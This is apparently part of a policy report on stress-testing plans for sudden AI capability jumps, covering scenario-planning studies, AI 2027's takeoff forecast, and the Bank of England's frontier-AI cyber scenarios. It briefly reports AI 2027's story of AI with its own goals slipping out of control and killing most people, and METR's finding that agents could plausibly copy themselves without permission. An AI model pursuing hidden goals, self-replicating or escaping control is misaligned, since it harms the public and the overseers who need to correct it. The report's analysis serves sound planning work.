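Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. MBA students chose business questions they cared about, estimated figures such as profit margin or market share, and put a range around each estimate. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People tend to mistakenly find a detailed story more likely than one of its parts alone, but this mistake can make them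 take seriously a future they would otherwise have dismissed.

Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. Schoemaker also had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who had read scenarios were more confident than the control group in their forecasts of matters such as Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. They knew less about their questions than Schoemaker's MBA students did about theirs, which may explain the difference.

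In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied the question outside the classroom. They ran one-day workshops at three American transport bodies that were considering real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, for the next 30 years. A few days beforehand, each expert said which investments the body should make and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. Each group discussed its scenario in the morning and judged which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch, everyone heard about all the scenarios. The experts answered the original questions again after each stage.

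At an ocean port, experts assessed 15 investments before and after a scenario workshop. Their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Of the 285 individual judgements, 198 changed, but some experts became surer and others less sure. If the same holds for AI, a department can't count on a set of scenarios to correct overconfidence.

The morning session, which used a single scenario, seemed to pull people towards that scenario. Among changed judgements on investments that a group had found useful, 63 per cent had become more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69 per cent had become less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed just over a third of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent for all experts. A team that reads only Take-Off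 may therefore come to favour whatever suits that scenario, and the scenario will have least effect on the team's firmest assumptions.

The third workshop is the most encouraging for anyone planning for shocks, because experts favoured more flexible strategies after it. At a federal agency, 27 experts recommended which of four strategies to use for investing in 13 types of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed the agency to specific projects, fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards. The share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent. For the benefits agency, a similarly flexible strategy might be a contract that lets it call in extra caseworkers at a month's notice.

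These results are weaker than they look. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group either, because the transport bodies wanted every expert's advice, so some judgements may have changed for reasons unrelated to the scenarios. The experts whose opinions shifted towards a group's verdict had also voted on that verdict, so a persuasive colleague could have caused both the verdict and the shift. The study's test of the shift to flexibility treats 351 recommendations from only 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

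None of the workshops can show whether the new judgements were better. The experts didn't have to live with the results of their recommendations, and the researchers measured opinions on the same day. More flexibility is not always an improvement, since it usually costs money. An agency that pays for spare caseworkers for ten years may never need them.

Departments that already use GO-Science's scenarios could collect better evidence themselves. They could randomly choose half of their policy teams to test a plan against the five scenarios plus a sudden jump in AI capability, while the other half spent the same number of hours reviewing their plans in the usual way. After the next surprisingly capable model was released, they could compare how many plans in each group needed emergency changes.

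## AI 2027 and its use in testing policies

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, tells one story month by month, whereas GO-Science's scenarios describe five versions of 2030 but give few dates for the events leading up to them. In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, and by December 2027 it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Planners can use the story's dates to check how quickly they could respond to a jump. The AI Futures Project has also proposed using such stories to find weaknesses in policies.

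*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design. Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a single ending might have made him and his co-authors look more certain than they were.

### How the acceleration works

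The sudden acceleration comes from a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the research that produces the next. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of work without AI that would match one week with it. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain achieves in two weeks what would take three without AI. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of progress in the story. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

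| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier | Best OpenBrain system on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | Agent-3-mini, from July |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

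The multiplier rises much less than the amount of AI labour, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 counts as 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed. Research on algorithms goes only four times as fast.

The later dates come from a separate calculation. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the path to superintelligence into steps. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need with no AI help and no extra computing power, then how much AI would shorten that time.

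| Milestone | Date in the story | Forecast median (80% interval) | Human-only time to the next milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 |
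| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research better than the best human, and much faster. A superhuman AI researcher can also decide which experiments are worth running. Humans alone would need about four years to get from the first to the second. If AI makes research 5 times faster, the step takes nearly ten months, and if it makes research 25 times faster, about two. If the speedup rises steadily from 5 to 25 times along the way, the step takes about five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, which brings their median estimate below four months.

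The same arithmetic compresses 118 years of human research, the sum of the three medians, into the nine months from March to December 2027. Nobody has done this research, so there is no data on how long it would take people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. Their interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so December 2027 is one possible date among many.

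### What an outsider would notice

AI improves quickly but continuously inside OpenBrain, while its customers see a sudden jump. They get a cheaper version of Agent-1 in late 2026, then nothing better from OpenBrain until it releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027. Agent-3-mini outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. The best models from other American companies that July are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January.

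In AI 2027, external evaluations give almost no warning. OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside testers a week before its release. It had promised to share models with AISI before deployment, but it defines deployment as public release, so AISI doesn't see the earlier systems. The company from the start of this report needs nine months to change its systems and waits for two surprising evaluations before it begins. Even if it started on the day Agent-3-mini came out, it would finish in April 2028, four months after superintelligence arrives.

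The secrecy in the AI 2027 scenario may not happen, but a planner can prepare for it with little effort by adding a trigger that doesn't depend on a model release. The trigger could be, for example, a developer's report that AI is doing a certain share of its research.

### Criticisms of the forecasts

To date the superhuman coder, the authors extended METR's time horizon trend and gave substantial weight to each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after

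*D* ÷ (1 − *r*) months.

With a first doubling of four months, that is 40 months if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last and 80 months if each is 5 per cent shorter. A small change in *r*, which is hard to estimate from a few years of data, therefore moves the date by more than three years. (The authors' models are more complicated, and mostly track computing power and better algorithms instead of calendar time.)

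Lifland defends the curve's shape by arguing that AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then have no limit, which steady doubling could never produce. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. Fithian's finding that difficulty keeps rising beyond 30 minutes gives some reason to doubt that, but nobody has tested AI on anything close to a 100-year task. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest limitation may be how hard it is to set the curve's shape. He chose the shape mainly by intuition, with some weight on how well it fitted past results.

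The authors have accepted several corrections. In December 2025 they replaced a graph of AI's progress on the AI 2027 site because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. Lifland credits a reader, Peter Johnson, with pointing out problems in the timeline model, and says a longer published critique led to further changes. He rejects that critique's broader argument that such forecasts have little value. His reply is reasonable for someone using the story to test a plan, who needs only a possible date, but much weaker for someone using the model to judge how likely 2027 is.

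Other critics doubt the speed of what follows. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* sets out what a 2,500-fold acceleration of research would take. AI could choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. Each would be a remarkable achievement, and the total depends on all four. If the saving in computing power were only fivefold, the acceleration would fall to 500-fold. *AI 2027* allowed for bottlenecks from the start, assuming that writing code 100 times as fast would speed up research only fivefold. In 2026 the AI Futures Project also added the training time companies need before they can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

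### How the predictions have done

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and put progress on the measurable ones at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the story. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project revised that to between 70 and 90 per cent. At the revised pace, the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028, if everything from April 2025 onwards took proportionately longer.

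The predictions varied widely around the average. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the story, while AI's contribution to research was far behind. According to a reply from one of the graders at Second Thoughts, the research score was low mostly because the AI Futures Project had changed its mind about the starting level. The AI Futures Project says it made its original estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It thought that by late 2025 the boost to research had only reached the level it had once assumed for early 2025. The shortfall in research matters more than the revenue figures because the acceleration in the story depends on AI speeding up research.

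The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all human cognitive work was 2027 when writing began, 2028 by publication, and later about 2030. Then, in spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's latest forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, so anyone who expects pauses would need later dates. Because these forecasters move their dates by a year or more between updates, a plan that works only if the jump comes in one particular year isn't much use.

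### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes a method for testing policies. Someone who proposes a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and looks for the point at which the story stops working. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story has already done what best serves their interests. The second question exposes plans that work only if a rival or a company acts against its own interests for no reason.

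One of the project's examples is a law that makes AI developers pay for harm their systems cause. The test puts the law into AI 2027:

1. Congress passes the law in 2026. It may stop some risky public releases.
2. By September 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to speed up its research 50-fold. It isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its goals.
3. A Chinese competitor is two months behind.
4. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead.

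The law does little to change the choice in the last step. It works through lawsuits after the harm, and courts may no longer exist if OpenBrain loses control of a superintelligent system. OpenBrain also expects to lose the race if it stops, and it could easily see that as worse than a fine.

A supporter of the law can reply that this is the wrong story. If the main danger is criminals using a public model, the company knows that victims can sue, so it delays the release until its safeguards are better. The project accepts this reply and agrees that a modest policy needn't solve everything, but it asks how far the writer had to change the expected future to make the policy matter. Supporters and opponents of the law can then argue about which danger is more likely, which is more productive than arguing about whether liability is good in principle.

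The project's second example, from its own work, shows how the method can change a plan. The team wanted America and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing the story, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote AI 2027 in a livelier style, says this technology would take one or two years to get ready. On AI 2027's dates, a pause before March 2027 would have required the work to begin by March 2026 at the latest. An organisation can find its own deadlines in the same way, by writing the story forwards until the plan needs something that doesn't exist yet, then counting back by the time it would take to develop.

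That work became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario assumes America will choose wisely, but that every other country will follow its own interests and cheat if it can. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage with the chips they missed. The agreement therefore has to achieve its aims within about that time.

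The story tests the Chinese side of the plan much harder than the American side, even though the plan depends on both. One reader objected that it never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, which politicians might have strong reasons to do. A company makes a similar mistake if its story assumes that its board will act as soon as a trigger is met. Most of Shell, for example, was slow to act on its planners' oil scenarios.

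A planner learns more when a policy fails the test than when it passes, because someone who wants a policy to succeed can usually write a story in which it does. The project compares a successful story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a bid that has no blueprint, but including a blueprint doesn't make a bid the best one.

### Playing the story out

Writers find it hard to act against their own plan, so the project also has other people play the actors. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people, in which each player follows the goals and incentives of an assigned role. The exercise begins in April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that comes close to a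 robust prediction. After that, governments may take extreme measures.

Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. Players have included staff from the leading AI companies and the US Congress. The project says many of them found the exercise useful for thinking about how events might unfold, and about 25 games helped shape AI 2027 itself.

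How often a game ends in war is weak evidence of the real chance of one, because the organisers choose the starting point and the players know that nobody will die. The exercise is more useful for revealing moves the writer missed. A company could run a smaller version in an afternoon, with one person playing a competitor, another an attacker and a third the firm's AI supplier. If the supplier's player doubles the price of the new model in the first hour, the company can check whether its contract allows that.

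### Does a vivid story spoil the test?

A detailed story is less probable than a vague one because more things have to come true. If each of ten events has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Lifland puts the chance of an AI having the particular goals described in AI 2027 at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, so the full story must be less likely than that. Yet readers often find a more detailed story more convincing. The project acknowledges this danger, noting that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

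Breaking a possibility into parts can have a similar effect. A manager might put the chance that AI seriously disrupts the business next year at 10 per cent. Asked separately about an attack, a price war, a supplier's failure and a wave of resignations, the same manager might give figures that add up to 25 per cent. Philip Tetlock describes experiments showing this effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After political experts had worked through detailed scenarios, their probabilities for a full set of alternatives added up to more than 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts were especially prone to this, although they are otherwise the better forecasters and the people a company would want at a scenario workshop.

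A stress test is still useful despite this error, because it shows only what would happen if the scenario occurred. The benefits agency in the previous section fails its test whether the chance of the jump is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

The error does matter when the organisation decides what to do about a failure. Suppose spare capacity costs £2 million a year and would prevent a loss of £30 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above about 7 per cent a year. If the true chance is 4 per cent but the board believes it is 10 because of a gripping story, the board will waste its money. A vivid story can also draw attention away from other threats, since Phadnis and colleagues found signs that working on a single scenario shifted experts' judgements towards it.

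A planner can reduce the problem by removing details from the story one at a time and checking whether the plan still fails. The liability example requires only that a company uses a very powerful system internally, can't tell whether it is safe, and has a rival close behind. It doesn't require a theft or a particular month. The probability of those three conditions occurring together is higher than that of the full story, and is more useful to estimate. People who haven't read the story should make the estimate.

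Leaving out every unlikely event would also be a mistake. Lifland points out that if there is a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event each month, a writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over three years is 67 per cent. He thinks AI 2027 probably contained too few such events, so in this respect the story may be too mild for a stress test.

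### The Citrini memo

Readers sometimes treat a story as a forecast even when they are told it isn't one. On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028 and written with Alap Shah. In it, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, consumer spending has collapsed and American shares have lost 38 per cent of their value. The preface, which OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

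Investors reacted to the memo anyway. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall in share prices might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which argued that the memo ignored basic macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Prices move for many reasons at once, so nobody can say how much of the fall the memo caused.

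Citadel's objection matters a great deal if the memo is a forecast, but less if it is a stress scenario. A pension fund can test whether it could still pay its members after a 38 per cent fall in shares, even if it doesn't believe the memo's explanation for the fall. The explanation matters when the fund wants to know which losses would happen together. If office workers lost their jobs in large numbers, a fund that had also invested in their mortgages would lose money on both the shares and the mortgages. A different cause, such as a war, might reduce share prices without affecting the mortgages.

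AI 2027 was intended as a prediction, but many readers fixed on the year in its title. That year was the forecast's single most likely one, but the median estimates behind the scenario were later. An organisation that circulates a dramatic scenario among its staff should expect some of them to mistake it for the official forecast. It can put the real forecast, with its range of dates, on the first page.

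## The Bank of England's scenarios for frontier AI

The Bank of England took three months to turn tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 into scenarios for the British financial system. Its first stress test to include frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, will not run until 2027. The scenarios appear in the July edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), by its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. Each scenario describes in a few paragraphs how software flaws could harm banks and their customers, without the characters or dates used in *AI 2027*.

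### From test results to three factors

The Bank begins with METR's time horizons, noting that the estimated doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about four. It also puts the latest models' 50 per cent time horizon at 16 hours, which METR had reported only as a minimum. This doesn't affect the Bank's scenarios, which contain no numbers, but a firm that used 16 hours in its own calculations could understate the jump in capability.

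For hacking, the Bank relies on AISI's narrow tasks and cyber ranges. It also notes that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to figure out how an unfamiliar program worked, which takes a human expert about 12 hours. A bank's security team might therefore have far less time to notice and stop an attack.

The Bank doesn't conclude that AI can already break into a well-defended bank, because AISI's ranges had no active defenders. It also cites METR's study of AI agents inside leading companies, which found in May that the agents plausibly had the means to set up copies of themselves without permission, but not robustly. METR wasn't testing attacks on other organisations, so this is only indirect evidence that models struggle to operate reliably and covertly. The Bank warns firms not to count on such limits lasting. Models have quickly become better at using tools and recovering from errors,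 which are skills an attacker needs against real defenders.

In the Bank's analysis, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends on three factors, one of which is how much further the models improve. An attacker has to find only one flaw that everyone else has overlooked, while a defender has to deal with all the important ones, so better autonomous hacking could favour attackers even if both sides had the same model.

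Another factor is how soon attackers get the models. The Bank expects restricted access, safeguards and high running costs to delay misuse but not prevent it. Criminals can bypass safeguards, take over a customer's account or steal a model's weights, and prices keep falling. The Bank estimates that open-weight models take four to eight months to catch up, close to AISI's later estimate of four to seven. The Bank adds that an open-weight model may become dangerous before it has fully caught up, because it is cheaper to run.

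The last factor is how fast firms adapt, which depends on much more than buying an AI tool. After finding a possible flaw, a firm has to rule out a false alarm, judge how serious the flaw is, find every system that contains it, and then write, test and install a fix. Suppose this takes a bank 20 days: two to check the flaw, three to find the affected systems, ten to test the fix and five to wait for a safe time to install it. AI that cuts the checking to an hour reduces the total only to about 18 days. If attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and now need five, the bank used to install its fix ten days before they could attack and now installs it about 13 days after, even with the AI tool.

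### How flaws could become a financial crisis

The Bank describes a best case, a worst case and an "alternative" scenario in between, in which the main danger is a failure at a supplier that many firms share.

| | Best case | Shared-supplier scenario | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further capability gains | No rapid gain in offensive ability | Further gains, but no reliable autonomous attacks at scale on well-defended targets | Rapid gains, including in offensive ability |
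| Spread to attackers | Slow | Enough to speed up attacks | Fast, through leaks or open-weight models |
| Firms' adaptation | Fast enough to stay ahead | Good at the largest firms, uneven elsewhere | Too slow |
| Unfixed flaws | Broadly stable | No rapid rise at most firms | Sharp rise |

In the best case, large firms, their main suppliers and important open-source projects fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them at scale. The harm comes mostly from the extra work. Firms install fixes constantly, some fixes cause outages, and money goes to defence instead of new products. Firms may also come to depend on a few AI companies to find and fix flaws, so a failure at one of them would weaken many defences at once. Attacks on other industries could still leave some companies unable to repay their loans, but the Bank assumes the effect on lenders stays small.

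In the shared-supplier scenario, the largest banks defend themselves well, but many firms use the same small software supplier or depend on the same telecoms network. An attack on the supplier can stop all of these firms. The supplier can also stop them by turning off its service as a precaution to contain an attack, and the firms may then struggle to reconnect at the same time.

Sharing a supplier makes a joint failure far more likely. Suppose five banks each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their payment systems next month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all five lose them is one in 10 billion. If the only risk is the failure of a supplier that all five use, the chance is one in 100. Each bank would record the same 1 per cent in its own risk register in both cases, so regulators have to look at the banks together to see the difference.

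In the worst case, flaws accumulate faster than firms can fix them. Attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms, or firms rush out untested fixes to stop the attackers. Suppliers can't help all their customers at once, and the disruption spreads to payments, trading, and the clearing and settlement that complete a trade after the parties agree to it. If nobody can tell how far the attack has gone, people may lose confidence in institutions that are still working normally.

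A backlog of unfixed flaws can remain after the jump in AI capability that caused it. Suppose a hypothetical firm can fix 120 flaws a month and receives 100. If a new model doubles the number it receives to 200, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 480 after six months. If the firm then doubles its capacity to 240, it still needs another year to clear the backlog. If attackers have a one in 1,000 chance of exploiting any particular flaw each month, a backlog of 480 gives them a 38 per cent chance of at least one success in a month.

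The Bank's scenarios show how one failure leads to another, but firms have to supply the numbers. For example, "quickly" could mean that attackers get the models in three months or in twelve. The three scenarios also leave out some plausible combinations of the factors. In one such combination, models stop improving, but existing abilities reach attackers within months, while smaller firms are still adapting. This is easy to imagine because it requires no further breakthrough and Kimi K3 completed an AISI range in July.

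### More patching, whoever is ahead

Firms need to install many more fixes, known as patches, in all three scenarios, because AI finds more flaws whether attackers or defenders use it. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal number. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fixes, even if it has no AI tools of its own.

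A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that in November the Bank and its fellow regulators warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that in December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find and deal with flaws within hours, not days. The invented bank's 18 days, described above, is far longer than that.

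But patching faster can cause outages. Suppose a bank makes 200 software changes a month and one in 200 causes an outage that customers notice, an average of one outage a month. If AI raises the number of changes fivefold, the bank should expect five. If its staff also rush the tests and double the share of changes that cause outages, it should expect ten. To keep outages at one a month, it would have to reduce that share to one in 1,000.

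A stress test that includes only successful attacks would miss the harm a faulty patch can do. A bank could install every fix on time, keep every attacker out and still fail its customers. Its test should therefore include both a break-in and a faulty patch, preferably one that arrives when the bank normally freezes software changes, such as at the end of the year.

### The tests the Bank runs

The Bank studies such failures mainly through its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). CORST examines how well firms can keep services running or restore them, and what happens to the rest of the financial system if they can't, whereas the 2009 tests examined banks' capital. The table draws on the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* and, for 2027, on Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which summarises the plans in the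 Bank's November report.

| Round | Scenario | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Unreliable data in a retail payments scheme | Published March 2023 |
| 2024 | Disruption to wholesale services, which financial institutions use among themselves | Published July 2025 |
| 2026 | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Due summer 2027 |
| 2027 | Disruption involving frontier AI | – |

The 2022 round dealt with unreliable data, which can be harder to recover from than a system that is switched off. If an attacker has altered payment records, restarting the system may spread the errors. The Bank of England concluded that firms should plan to reduce harm to customers as well as to find another way to send payments. For example, a bank could lend money to a customer whose wages haven't arrived. The FPC also used the results to revise its impact tolerance for payments, which is the amount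 of disruption it is prepared to accept. An operational test can use this tolerance as its pass mark.

In 2024 participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. One finding was that when an attacker gets into one firm, others may cut their links to it for safety, but this can spread the disruption if they also lose their connection to the systems that process payments and trades. The Bank therefore wants firms to understand which connections they can safely keep. This matters even more if AI makes attacks faster, because firms will have less time to decide whether to disconnect.

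The Bank launched the 2026 round in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The round's scenario, a cloud failure, is a reasonable substitute for part of the shared-supplier scenario, because customers lose the same services whether the cause is an AI attack or a faulty cable. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one provider. But an attacker, unlike a faulty cable, may corrupt the backups first or return after the firm restores its systems, so passing the cloud test doesn't show that a firm could recover from an attack.

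The 2027 round is meant to examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. To match the Bank's worst case, its scenario would have to disrupt several firms at once, overload their suppliers and include at least one failed patch.

CBEST, another of the Bank's programmes, tests whether attackers could break into a firm's systems. Security specialists use intelligence about real attackers to imitate an attack. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities. Without that update, a firm could pass a test based on attackers working at human speed and still be breached by AI agents using the same methods much faster.

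### Can a firm rebuild in time?

In July the Bank of England questioned whether the current recovery standard was still high enough. For the most important systems, it suggested "bare metal" rebuilds, in which a firm reinstalls everything on empty machines in an isolated environment, and stand-in facilities that provide a minimum service during the rebuild.

A simple reverse stress test can show whether a firm needs them. Suppose a payments company aims to restore its service within 24 hours. Each system takes ten hours to rebuild, and the company has enough engineers to rebuild two at a time. If attackers destroy four systems, the company recovers in 20 hours and passes. If they destroy five, it needs 30 hours and fails. If the engineers must first wait five hours for a supplier busy with other customers, rebuilding even three systems takes 25 hours. The company would not discover these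 failures in its usual exercise, which assumes one failed system and a supplier that responds promptly.

The company could hire more engineers, simplify its systems, or build a stand-in service that handles only urgent payments. The stand-in may be the best choice if the whole industry needs the same specialists during an attack.

### From April 2026 to the 2027 test

At the earliest, the 2027 test will begin almost nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the Bank launches it in April, as it did in 2026, the gap will be a year, in which AISI's time horizon would grow almost sixfold on its February trend. If the findings take as long as they did in the 2026 round, they will come out in summer 2028, more than two years after the result that prompted the test.

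The delay has some benefit, because a scenario written in 2027 can use better evidence. By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through AISI's hardened range. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as finding no evidence that the acceleration would slow. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC notes that AI agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control.

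The best case assumed that AI would not gain offensive abilities rapidly, which now looks false. The shared-supplier scenario still fits the evidence, because the December test had no human security team to evade. That scenario would be a more sensible starting point for a firm's plans in 2027, with the worst case as the stress scenario.

British authorities did respond quickly to the April result in other ways. By 18 May, the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, had published advice to firms in a joint statement with the Bank and the Treasury, according to FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026). The statement told boards to learn about the risks, replace software that suppliers no longer support, fix flaws faster, check third-party and open-source software, and prepare to recover. It also suggested considering insurance.

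The statement was useful advice, but it didn't set a deadline or a measure of success, and its footnote says it is "not intended to introduce new expectations". A firm that thought it met the rules in March could therefore still think so in June without having changed anything. The authorities also described the threat more forcefully than the remedy. They said that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, but didn't mention the practical limits that the Bank described two months later.

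In July the Bank launched its Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, in which firms with access to advanced models discuss threats and defensive uses with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. Early warnings could save time, but the forum may not reach the small suppliers that could bring down several banks, because members need access to the models. Sharing information also can't show whether a firm would restore its service within 24 hours.

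Two exercises come closer to filling the gap. In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together firms and authorities, simulated the failure of a global cloud provider. The Bank then scheduled a December exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The December exercise directly addresses the new threat, eight months after the April result, but it tests the authorities rather than the firms' own recovery.

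In a joint survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Those firms have enough reason to run their own test before the Bank invites them to one. They can use the method the Bank published alongside the findings of its 2024 round, which is meant to help firms work out how an operational failure could become a financial crisis.

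### Voluntary tests and slow findings

Participation in CORST is voluntary, so a firm that expects to do badly can decline. The Bank of England invites all the firms it considers important to the financial system, but on rotation, so some may miss the 2027 round. Companies outside financial regulation can take part as observers and advisers, although in the shared-supplier scenario the disruption may start with them.

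The Bank calls CORST an exploratory tool for studying the financial system, and says its findings are also relevant to firms that don't take part. Firms that volunteer may also be more candid about their weaknesses. These are good reasons for making participation voluntary in a test meant to discover how problems spread, but they give little assurance to customers of a bank that didn't take part. For suppliers, the Bank points to Britain's regime for "critical third parties", which gives regulators powers over companies whose failure could threaten financial stability. In July the Bank was still stressing the need to put that regime into operation.

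Firms outside the 2026 round also have to wait more than a year from its launch for the general findings. Participants can learn from the exercise sooner, but the firms with the fewest resources may depend most on published lessons. The Bank could publish urgent findings early, without naming firms, and the detailed analysis later.

In its response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI in financial services, the Bank said it was working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational tests. The plan for 2027 sets a date for this work, which shows that the Bank is acting but doesn't rebut a complaint that it is moving too slowly.

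Most of the measures so far rely on existing rules. The regulators' proposed guidance on cyber risk, open for comment until 26 February 2027, explains how current requirements apply and adds no new ones. The practices they published in November are also non-binding. The regulators can therefore revise their advice as the models change, but firms are free to move slowly. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has suggested that existing rules may not be enough for AI systems that act on their own. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quotes her as saying that it is probably unrealistic to have a person approve everything these systems do.

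Some evidence suggests that written plans fail in realistic exercises. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) quotes Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA and sits on the FPC, as saying that firms' plans failed in a simulated attack on cables and satellites. The exercise wasn't a test of AI, but it involved the kind of shared infrastructure that causes the damage in the Bank's middle scenario.

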